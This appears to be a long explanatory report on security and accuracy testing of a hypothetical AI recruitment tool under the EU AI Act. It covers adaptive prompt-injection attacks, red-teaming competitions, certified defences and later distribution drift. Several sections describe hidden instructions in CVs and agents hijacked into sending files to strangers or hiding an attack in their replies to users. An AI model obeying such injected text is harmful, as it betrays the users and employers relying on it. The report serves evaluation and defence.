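Critics of adversarial machine learning object that researchers defend against attackers who do not exist. Apruzzese and colleagues titled a paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" to make this point. An attacker with full knowledge of a model calculates gradients to find the changes that raise its loss. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team drew on both industry and academia and could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), by Grosse and colleagues, also seeks threat models closer to practice.

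*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) develops the objection for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders cannot access a deployed model's gradients or freely query it. The properties of network traffic also depend on one another, so attackers cannot change each one at will. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers, while most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little benefit. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already questioned how the usual research measure, the share of altered test inputs that a model still classifies correctly, applies to real deployments.

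Much of this applies to the recruitment tool. An applicant does not have the model's parameters but can paste white text into a CV without any mathematics. A company that spent its whole testing budget on gradient attacks could miss the attack that applicants are most likely to try.

However, the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Attackers rarely publish their methods, and a company that finds a manipulated CV usually cannot tell whether its author used gradients, trial and error or luck. An attacker may also reach the same result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who repeatedly changes a file at random and keeps the best version. Gradients mainly help the tester find weaknesses with fewer attempts.

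Testers need that advantage because attackers outnumber them. Suppose one in 10,000 wordings exploits a weakness in the tool. A tester who tries 500 random wordings has a 5% chance of finding one. If 2,000 applicants try five wordings each, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A successful applicant may then share the wording online.

Weak tests have also misled researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Some of them made standard gradient attacks fail without removing the errors those attacks are designed to find. Attacks adapted to the defences circumvented seven of the nine.

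A sensible threat model therefore assumes that the attacker knows a lot about the system, but has realistic goals and can change only what a real attacker could. The recruitment company can give its testers the system prompt and the model's parameters, but should still restrict them to CVs that a person could plausibly submit. It should also run the test with only the knowledge an applicant would normally have, and report both results. If manipulated CVs succeed in 3% of cases with normal knowledge and 18% with full knowledge, the 18% is not in itself a breach, because the Act does not require a system to withstand an attacker who knows everything. But the lower rate depends on secrecy, and the company could lose that protection as soon as someone leaks the prompt.

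## Why a single penetration test or a fixed set of attacks misses new ones

Suppose the software company finishes its threat model in September 2027 and has testers attack the recruitment tool in October. No attack exceeds the company's limits, so it signs the test report and starts selling the tool. The report is good evidence that the tool resisted those attacks that month, but much weaker evidence about the attacks applicants will try in 2029. Yet Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the tool's lifecycle.

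Article 9 of the Act requires testing before a system goes on the market, but the provider chooses the method. The Act does not prescribe a penetration test or any particular set of attacks.

### What the two methods establish

In a penetration test, authorised testers search for exploitable weaknesses within an agreed time and scope. According to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's page *CHECK penetration testing*, they use the tools and techniques an adversary might. They decide what to try as they go, so two teams can find different weaknesses in the same system.

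A fixed attack collection is a stored set of attack inputs that a tester replays unchanged against each system or version. For the recruitment tool, it could be 4,000 CVs with hidden instructions, which a program could submit overnight. A well-known public example is AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich built for AI agents, systems in which a language model uses tools such as email or a calendar. AgentDojo gives the agent an ordinary task and places malicious instructions in the data the agent reads during the task.

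According to NCSC guidance reposted by the website Cybertzar, a good penetration test can show that the tested components follow good practice and have no common or publicly known vulnerabilities, but only "at the time of the test". NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* adds that testers often have a narrow scope because they lack time, while attackers can take as long as they need. Attackers can also use methods that testers avoid for fear of damaging a live system.

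A single penetration tester can miss most of the vulnerabilities in a system. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals to spend at least ten hours each testing a university network of about 8,000 computers. Together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, but each found only 3 to 13. Most of the testers found the same two, while only one or two people found most of the others. Even the most productive tester therefore missed nearly three quarters of the 49, and an eleventh tester would probably have found new ones. The recruitment tool is much smaller than a university network, so its testers' findings would probably overlap more. The study's scoring also rewarded difficult finds, which may have led some testers to skip easy ones.

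A fixed set of attacks covers less than a penetration test, but its results are easier to interpret. A pass shows that one version of the tool, with particular settings, resisted a known list of inputs.

### The argument against relying on one pass

The argument has three premises:

- A test covers only attacks that the testers knew and tried by a certain date.
- Attackers adapt to the defence they face.
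- The system, its components and the attackers' tools change after the test.

If all three are true, a pass does not put an upper limit on the risk in later use. Few would dispute that a test covers only what the testers tried, but a large enough sample of attacks might also tell us about the attacks nobody tried, as an opinion poll tells us about people nobody asked. Whether it does depends on how the testers chose their sample and how often an attacker can try.

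### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose the testers draw 300 manipulated CVs at random from a large pool and submit each one once, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if all *n* attempts fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* at that confidence level.

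A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ:

| Attempts | If 1% of attempts succeed | If 0.1% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |

To keep the chance of success below 5% for someone who tries 200 times, the company would need to hold the success rate per attempt below about 0.026%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 11,700 attempts, all of them unsuccessful.

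The 1% limit holds only for attempts drawn at random from the testers' pool. Attackers look for a wording that works, and the pool may not contain it. For example, if every CV in the pool is in English, the result does not measure how the system handles instructions in Polish.

The attempts must also be independent. If the testers made 20 versions of each of 15 CVs, and the tool treated all versions of a CV alike, the 300 attempts would give only 15 independent results. If none succeeded, the testers could conclude only that the success rate is below about 18%, rather than below 1%.

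An attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The staff tried to make the agent carry out five malicious tasks, such as sending someone's files to a stranger. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when they repeated each attack 25 times.

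If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The observed rise was much smaller, which suggests that some attacks worked nearly every time and others almost never. A test with one attempt per attack therefore understates the risk from a persistent attacker, but putting an average rate into the formula can overstate it.

The same uncertainty applies to the recruitment tool. A success rate of 1% could mean that one wording in a hundred works with every CV, so an applicant who tries 200 random wordings will probably succeed. It could also mean that every wording works with one CV in a hundred, so 99% of applicants would fail however often they tried. The company can tell these cases apart only if its testers try many wordings on each of many CVs and report the results for each CV.

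### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. Research on image classifiers has repeatedly shown how much this knowledge matters. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that circumvented seven of nine defences while keeping to the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen. One of the two remaining defences, which trained the model on attacked images, reached 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

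Such failures continued after authors began attacking their own defences adaptively, which few had done earlier but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defences they selected from leading conferences. They reduced accuracy well below the claimed level in every case, though not always to zero. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' authors had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

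Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample. Still, the result should concern a provider that tests its own system, because people who build a defence tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

Language models have the same problem. For its January 2025 tests, CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote the attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others, so that the attacks could not succeed just by fitting the tasks they were written on. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. This version of Claude had resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, so a tester who only replayed those would have reported good progress. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated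 travel, banking and messaging settings, though they were developed only on office tasks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports attacks on twelve published defences for language models, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the type of attack most likely to work against each defence and gave it a large computing budget. For most defences, the attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases.

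AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Against Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, a separate program that screens inputs for attacks, did somewhat better, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

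Other teams have found smaller but still large gaps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against indirect prompt injection in more than half of cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a small language model, defences that did well against stored attacks failed against adaptive ones in up to 50% of cases.

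None of these rates predicts how often a job applicant would succeed. Nasr and colleagues let some of their attacks use the screening program's confidence scores, while an applicant never sees the recruitment tool's scores. But a CV-writing agency could open a paid account, search for wording that raises scores and sell it to applicants. The studies also show that new attacks can succeed very often even when stored attacks rarely do, so a provider cannot infer one rate from the other.

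### Public competitions

A competition brings in far more people than a company could hire, and gives them a financial reason to find something new. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the AI security company Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 language models to break the rules in 44 simulated deployments. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every targeted behaviour. Instructions hidden in data, the kind an applicant could put in a CV, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in direct conversation.

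The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten, most models broke them for nearly all behaviours. These rates are high partly because every replayed attack had already worked on some model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. An attack now counted only if the agent's reply to the user also met certain conditions, usually including that it hid the attack. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the conditions and scenarios had changed since the first competition, these figures cannot show whether models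 had improved.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If the participants had been running out of attacks that worked, the growth would have slowed. The successes were spread unevenly across scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 for each of its 37 scenarios, and succeeded in 13 of them. If all 324 attempts on a scenario failed, that would show only that the success rate was below about 1% for attempts like those of the participants.

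Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, but they may be more skilled than the competition's participants, particularly if they have better AI models to help them. Later attackers could therefore exceed these rates.

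The organisers evidently do not think one round is enough. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security evaluations must keep changing because attackers keep looking for new methods.

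### What changes after the test

By the autumn of 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks from these competitions succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team then tested whether a stronger attacker would do better. It built 100 scenarios in which a model had an ordinary task and the attacker tried to make the model take one unrelated, harmless action. The attacker was a group of 16 cooperating AI agents, and the team varied which language model the agents used.

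The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded within 150 queries:

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

None of the three weaker attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios, which by the rule of thumb above puts each one's success rate below about 3%. The strongest attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios with 150 queries and in 34 with up to 320. The model was the same throughout, so a tester using only the weaker attackers would have given a correct report that badly underestimated the risk from the strongest one.

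The experiment tested the models under harsher conditions than ordinary use. The team switched off the defences that Google places around its models, and a model may have less reason to refuse a harmless action than a harmful one. In a separate test with these defences switched on, the team allowed a different attacker 25 queries per scenario against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attacker succeeded in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, even though Gemini 3.6 Flash is the weakest of the three models in the table.

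Attackers are also getting better at exploiting ordinary software. Suppose the recruitment company's testers find a flaw in the program that extracts text from CVs but judge that no applicant has the skill to exploit it. The company might accept the risk and write that assumption into its threat model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows how quickly such an assumption can become outdated. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A company that had extrapolated that trend would have underestimated the best AI model.

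Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview is much better at finding new weaknesses. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to secure important software, so the organisations may simply have searched more. In curl, which has been widely audited, the model found only one minor flaw. The main lesson for the recruitment company is to review known weaknesses it left unfixed because they seemed too hard to exploit.

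*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a marked improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. In other work, AISI showed that the measured ability of AI agents depends on how much computing power the tester allows them. A company that tests with little computing power may therefore underestimate even today's attackers.

It is less certain that skill at attacking software carries over to attacks on AI systems. Among the five models Kurakin and colleagues compared, those with higher scores on a software-exploitation benchmark were mostly better at prompt injection too, but five is too few to establish a general rule.

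The tool can also change even if the company does not touch its own code. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. 30% worked on the version of Kimi K2 that reasons before it answers, and 35% on the version that does not. A supplier's update could therefore make the recruitment tool safer or less safe than the version in the test report.

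The evidence supports all three premises, so a pass does not limit later risk by itself. To treat it as a limit, the company would also have to assume that the tool will stay the same and that attackers will be no better than its testers. The pass is still useful because many applicants would only copy wording they found online, and a tool that resists the well-known wordings will stop most of them. Some protections also work regardless of the attacker's skill. For example, if the tool reliably stops reading any CV after 60 seconds, nobody can make it spend an hour on one.

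### What fixed collections are good for

Supporters of fixed collections rightly reply that only identical tests make results comparable. Suppose the company replaces its language model in 2028 and runs the same 4,000 manipulated CVs through both versions. If 12 attacks that failed against the old version succeed against the new one, the company has found a regression. A new penetration test might miss it because the testers would try different attacks.

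Adaptive tests cannot fully replace stored attacks either. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that writes new attacks for AgentDojo's scenarios. These attacks succeeded at least some of the time against most defences that had stopped the stored ones. But in a few cases, mainly with weak defences, they did worse than the stored attacks because the program was not allowed to repeat a stored attack. A company that ran only the new attacks would have underestimated how vulnerable its system was in those cases.

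The reliability of a comparison depends on which attacks are in the collection. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks across models, none of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Of the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% also worked on each of the other models. A provider could therefore report an attack success rate of 0% by collecting its attacks from weak models. *PIArena* (2026) also found that defences that work on one collection often fail on another. A collection also becomes less useful once developers have tuned a system to it.

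The reply therefore justifies keeping fixed collections, but it does not show that a system with a good score will resist new attacks. A bad score is more conclusive, because an attack that works in the test will probably also work for an attacker who finds it.

### Guarantees within a stated set of changes

Certified robustness avoids the problem of untried attacks by proving that no permitted change can alter the answer, rather than searching for one that does. Suppose the company could prove that replacing one word in a CV with a synonym from a fixed list never raises its score by more than 0.5 points. A CV with a score of 40 would then need at least 20 replacements to reach the threshold of 50, however skilled its author and however many versions they tried. The guarantee would still hold as attackers improved, but the company would need a new proof for each new version of the model.

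A certificate holds only for a defined set of permitted changes. This one covers synonym substitutions, so it would not cover a hidden paragraph of instructions. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that broke certified defences for images. If a proof is correct and the software follows it, such an attack can succeed only with changes outside the certified set. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability, at least for models that process both images and text.

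For language models, ordinary software around the model can offer something similar. *AutoDojo* describes two systems, ROPE and CaMeL, that track where each piece of information comes from and restrict what it may influence. Rewording an attack does not get past them if their rules are correct. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked the model's answers in separate program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, which puts that attacker's success rate below about 0.02%. Someone might still find a form of the secret that the filter does not detect, so this result is not a proof.

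The recruitment company could use such software to stop a CV from making the tool send emails or reveal another applicant's address. But the software couldn't stop a CV from affecting its own score, because the tool exists to score applicants by what their CVs say. Guarantees of this kind therefore work well for protecting confidentiality and preventing unwanted actions, but they don't stop applicants from manipulating the rankings.

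### The cost of adaptive tests

The practical objection to adaptive testing is that it is expensive and hard to repeat. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate it, because each defence needs its own attack. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, an automatic search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The whole competition had more than 500 participants, and few companies can hire that many people.

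The results of Kurakin and colleagues show that automation has since become more capable, and it may not cost much. If the recruitment company gave an automatic attacker 320 queries for each of 200 CVs, it would need 64,000 runs of the tool. At the €0.10 per application it charges customers, these would be worth €6,400, plus the cost of the attacking model. Penetration tests may become cheaper too. Lin and colleagues put the cost of one AI tester at $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. A more expensive configuration of the same system outperformed nine of their ten professionals, but it also reported more false alarms than the professionals did.

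Kurakin and colleagues found that other researchers cannot rerun most published adaptive attacks on new models, because their developers withhold the code or attacking models for fear of misuse. The one openly available attack they could rerun succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios. A provider that relied on it might conclude that its system was secure when the attack was merely weak.

A successful attack is easier to check than a failed one. Another tester can resubmit the same input, although it may not work every time because language models vary their answers. A failure, however, depends on how hard and how well the tester tried. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack that never came close enough to success to provide feedback for improving it. The paper does not count this as evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks, and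 limits its claim to stored ones.

The objection is a good reason not to demand a full adaptive test after every small update, but a fixed collection of attacks still can't replace an adaptive test. If the recruitment company reports that an adaptive test found nothing, it should at least record the attacker's knowledge and access, who or what carried out the attack, the date, the system version, and the number of attempts per CV.

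## Why a benchmark that resembles the training data hides drift

Attack tests become outdated as attackers find new methods, but accuracy tests can become outdated without any attack, because job markets, application forms and employers' requirements change. Most accuracy tests cannot detect these changes because developers usually take the test examples from the same collection as the training examples. The result measures accuracy under the conditions in which the developer gathered the data, while Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle.

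### Random splits and repeated tests

The recruitment company split its 100,000 past applications at random, so its training data and test set have nearly the same distribution. A high test score is evidence only about applications from that distribution, which the company fixed when it chose which past applications to collect.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the measured error as an average over the test set. Let *xᵢ* be one of *n* test applications, *yᵢ* its correct answer and *f* the tool. As before, *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

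Test error = (1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

This average estimates *E*(*P*), the expected error on the distribution *P* from which the examples came. Suppose the tool scores 94% in 2027 and the company repeats the test in 2029 with the same tool, applications and recruiters' marks. The score is 94% again. The applications that employers received in the meantime do not appear in the formula, so they cannot affect the result.

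The score may still move a little, because language models vary their answers and a supplier may alter a model that it hosts. Repeating the test is a sensible way to find such changes in the tool, but it cannot detect changes in the world. A bigger test set of the same kind would not help. With 10,000 applications the margin of error is about half a percentage point, and more would reduce it, but the test would still measure accuracy on old applications.

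A random split can also overstate how well a tool performed in its own period. If the applications date from 2022 to 2026, some from 2026 end up in the training data and some from 2022 in the test set. The company then tests the tool on applications that are older than some of those it was trained on. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this "temporal bias" and describes it as one of two biases that invalidate many published results on detecting attacks.

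The remedy is to split the data by date. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for loans, with a training cutoff at the end of 2009 and a separate test for each year from 2010 to 2018. Nine yearly results can reveal a decline that one pooled result would hide. But the data must cover enough time, because if all the company's applications came from a single month, no split could reveal drift. Even a good split by date ends with the last application collected, so it can show how quickly the tool lost accuracy in the past but not how accurate it will be in 2029.

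### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

*P*(*x*, *y*), the relative frequency of each pair of application and correct answer, can be broken down in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*)

*P*(*x*) is the frequency of application *x*, and *P*(*y*) is the frequency of answer *y*, such as "qualified". *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the correct answer for application *x*. *P*(*x* | *y*) is the frequency of *x* among applications whose correct answer is *y*. If *Q* is the distribution at a later date, researchers distinguish three kinds of drift by which part has changed:

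| Kind of drift | Formula | Recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *Q*(*x*) ≠ *P*(*x*), but *Q*(*y* \| *x*) = *P*(*y* \| *x*) | Many people changing careers start to apply. Recruiters would judge any given CV as they did before. |
| Label shift | *Q*(*y*) ≠ *P*(*y*), but *Q*(*x* \| *y*) = *P*(*x* \| *y*) | A job site adds a one-click button, and the share of unqualified applicants rises. Qualified and unqualified applicants each look the same as before. |
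| Concept drift | *Q*(*y* \| *x*) ≠ *P*(*y* \| *x*) | A new law requires care assistants to hold a certificate. A CV without one used to be good enough and no longer is. |

The formulas overlap because when qualified applicants become rarer, a borderline CV is also less likely to belong to one of them, so label shift usually changes *P*(*y* | *x*) as well. The term "concept drift" is most useful when reserved for changes in the standard of judgement or in the meaning of what applicants write. Usage varies, however. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* uses the term for any change in the joint distribution, and some medical researchers use it for the resulting loss of performance.

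Under concept drift, an improved tool can score lower on an old test. Suppose the certificate law changes the correct answer for 500 of the 10,000 stored applications, and the tool had judged all 500 correctly by the old rule. If the company retrains the tool to follow the new law, its score on the old test drops from 94% to 89%, although the tool has become more accurate. A company that relied on the stored marks might reject the better version.

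### Two calculations

Suppose the tool still scores 94% on its old test, but 30% of this year's applications come from a new group, such as people changing careers, and the tool judges only 70% of those correctly. If the remaining applications resemble the old ones, the tool's accuracy in use is:

0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 70% = 65.8% + 21% = 86.8%

The error rate has more than doubled, from 6% to 13.2%. Including a few career changers in the old test would hardly have helped. If they had made up 1% of the test, the score would have been about 93.8%, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation. The company would have noticed the problem only by reporting that group's score separately, and with only 100 such applications, that score would have been imprecise.

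Label shift can be harder to notice because overall accuracy may rise. Suppose the tool has a sensitivity of 90% (another name for recall) and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it places 95% of unqualified applicants below the threshold. Neither figure changes, but the share of qualified applicants falls from 20% to 5%. For 2,000 applications, the results are:

| | 20% qualified | 5% qualified |
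|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants above the threshold | 360 of 400 | 90 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants above the threshold | 80 of 1,600 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94.75% |
| Precision | 82% | 49% |

More than half of the people on the shortlist are now unqualified. Accuracy has still risen slightly, because the tool is better at recognising unqualified applicants than qualified ones, and there are now more unqualified applicants. A program that rejected everyone would be 95% accurate, which is higher than the tool's accuracy.

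A test set with an artificial balance causes the same problem from the start. If the company had tested on equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, it would have measured a precision of almost 95%. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* calls this "spatial bias", the other of its two biases. It occurs when the share of malicious examples in a test doesn't match any realistic deployment.

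Under pure label shift, the company could correct its figures without a new test by estimating the new share of qualified applicants and recalculating precision from the old sensitivity and specificity. This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay constant, and evidence from hospitals suggests that they often do not.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test and WILDS

In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, following the original method as closely as they could. ImageNet's makers had collected photographs from the internet and paid people to confirm what each one showed. Recht's team collected new photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, from a similar period, and gave annotators nearly the same task. Every model they tested did worse on the new set, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

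Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder than the old ones. With 10,000 images, chance could account for about one point of the difference in scores. Researchers had also spent years choosing whichever models scored best on the old test, but each extra point on that test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If overuse of the old test had caused the difference, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

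Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason for the drop in accuracy. Recht's team had matched old and new images by the share of annotators who agreed with the label, but only about ten people had judged each image. With so few judges, an unclear photograph sometimes gets a high share by luck, and the new pool contained more unclear photographs than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs. When 40 new people judged each image, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

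The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence of drift and better evidence of how much a score depends on which examples are selected. Recht and colleagues also built a test from the images in the same pool on which annotators agreed most, and the models scored about 2 points higher on it than on the original test. Scores differed by about 14 points between their easiest and hardest versions, although the photographs in every version were correctly labelled. The recruitment company could likewise raise its score without improving the tool by leaving out applications on which its recruiters disagreed.

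Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, studied larger differences between training and use. They assembled ten datasets in which the test examples come from other places, periods or sources than the training examples, or in which the score is that of the worst-served group. These are five of their results for models trained in the standard way:

| Task | Comparison score | Score after the shift |
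|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs from new regions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Recognising toxic comments, worst-served demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classifying land use in later satellite images, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing code from new software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The 93.2% score for tumours comes from other images from the training hospitals, so part of the gap could arise because the new hospital's images are harder. The wheat comparison avoids this problem because both models were tested on photographs from the new regions, but only one had been trained on some photographs from those regions. The 13.7-point gap therefore comes from the difference in training data, not from the difficulty of the test.

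The satellite image models showed a gap between regions only on images from later years. A provider could therefore test its tool on old data, find no unequal performance between groups, and still serve some groups worse later. For the recruitment tool, a satisfactory result for applicants over 55 in 2027 would not guarantee one in 2029.

Koh and colleagues chose their datasets because the drops were large, so the figures don't measure how often a shift does damage. They do show that a model can score high on familiar data and very poorly elsewhere. The team also tried three special training methods to solve the problem, but none brought a clear improvement outside the dataset of toxic comments.

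### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital records software, released a model that warns staff which patients may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

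*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores rank patients, with 0.5 being chance. It was only 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for this first version across several external validations.

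A tool can be less accurate in use than on its benchmark even without drift over time. The Michigan patients differed from Epic's, and so did the definition of sepsis used to label them. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, a definition the team considered imprecise. An employer could likewise find the recruitment tool less accurate than claimed if it defined a qualified applicant differently from the recruiters who labelled the test set.

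Epic released a revised version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It beat the first version everywhere, and its AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 was broadly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. To make the sites comparable, the team set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

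| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Precision was lowest in Michigan because the model raised false alarms there for a much larger share of patients without sepsis. If the sites had differed only in how common sepsis was, precision would have been lowest at MetroHealth. Recalculating precision from the sepsis rate alone would therefore have given the wrong result, because specificity also differed between sites. The thresholds differed too, and at Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan.

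The figures also leave out some of the patients who needed a warning most. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and it excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Anyone comparing two validations has to check for such exclusions before attributing a difference to drift.

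### Studies that follow systems over time

Differences between hospitals show the effect of changing the setting, but lifecycle performance concerns the same system in the same place over time. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) examined four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time, so repeating the original test would have given the same result.

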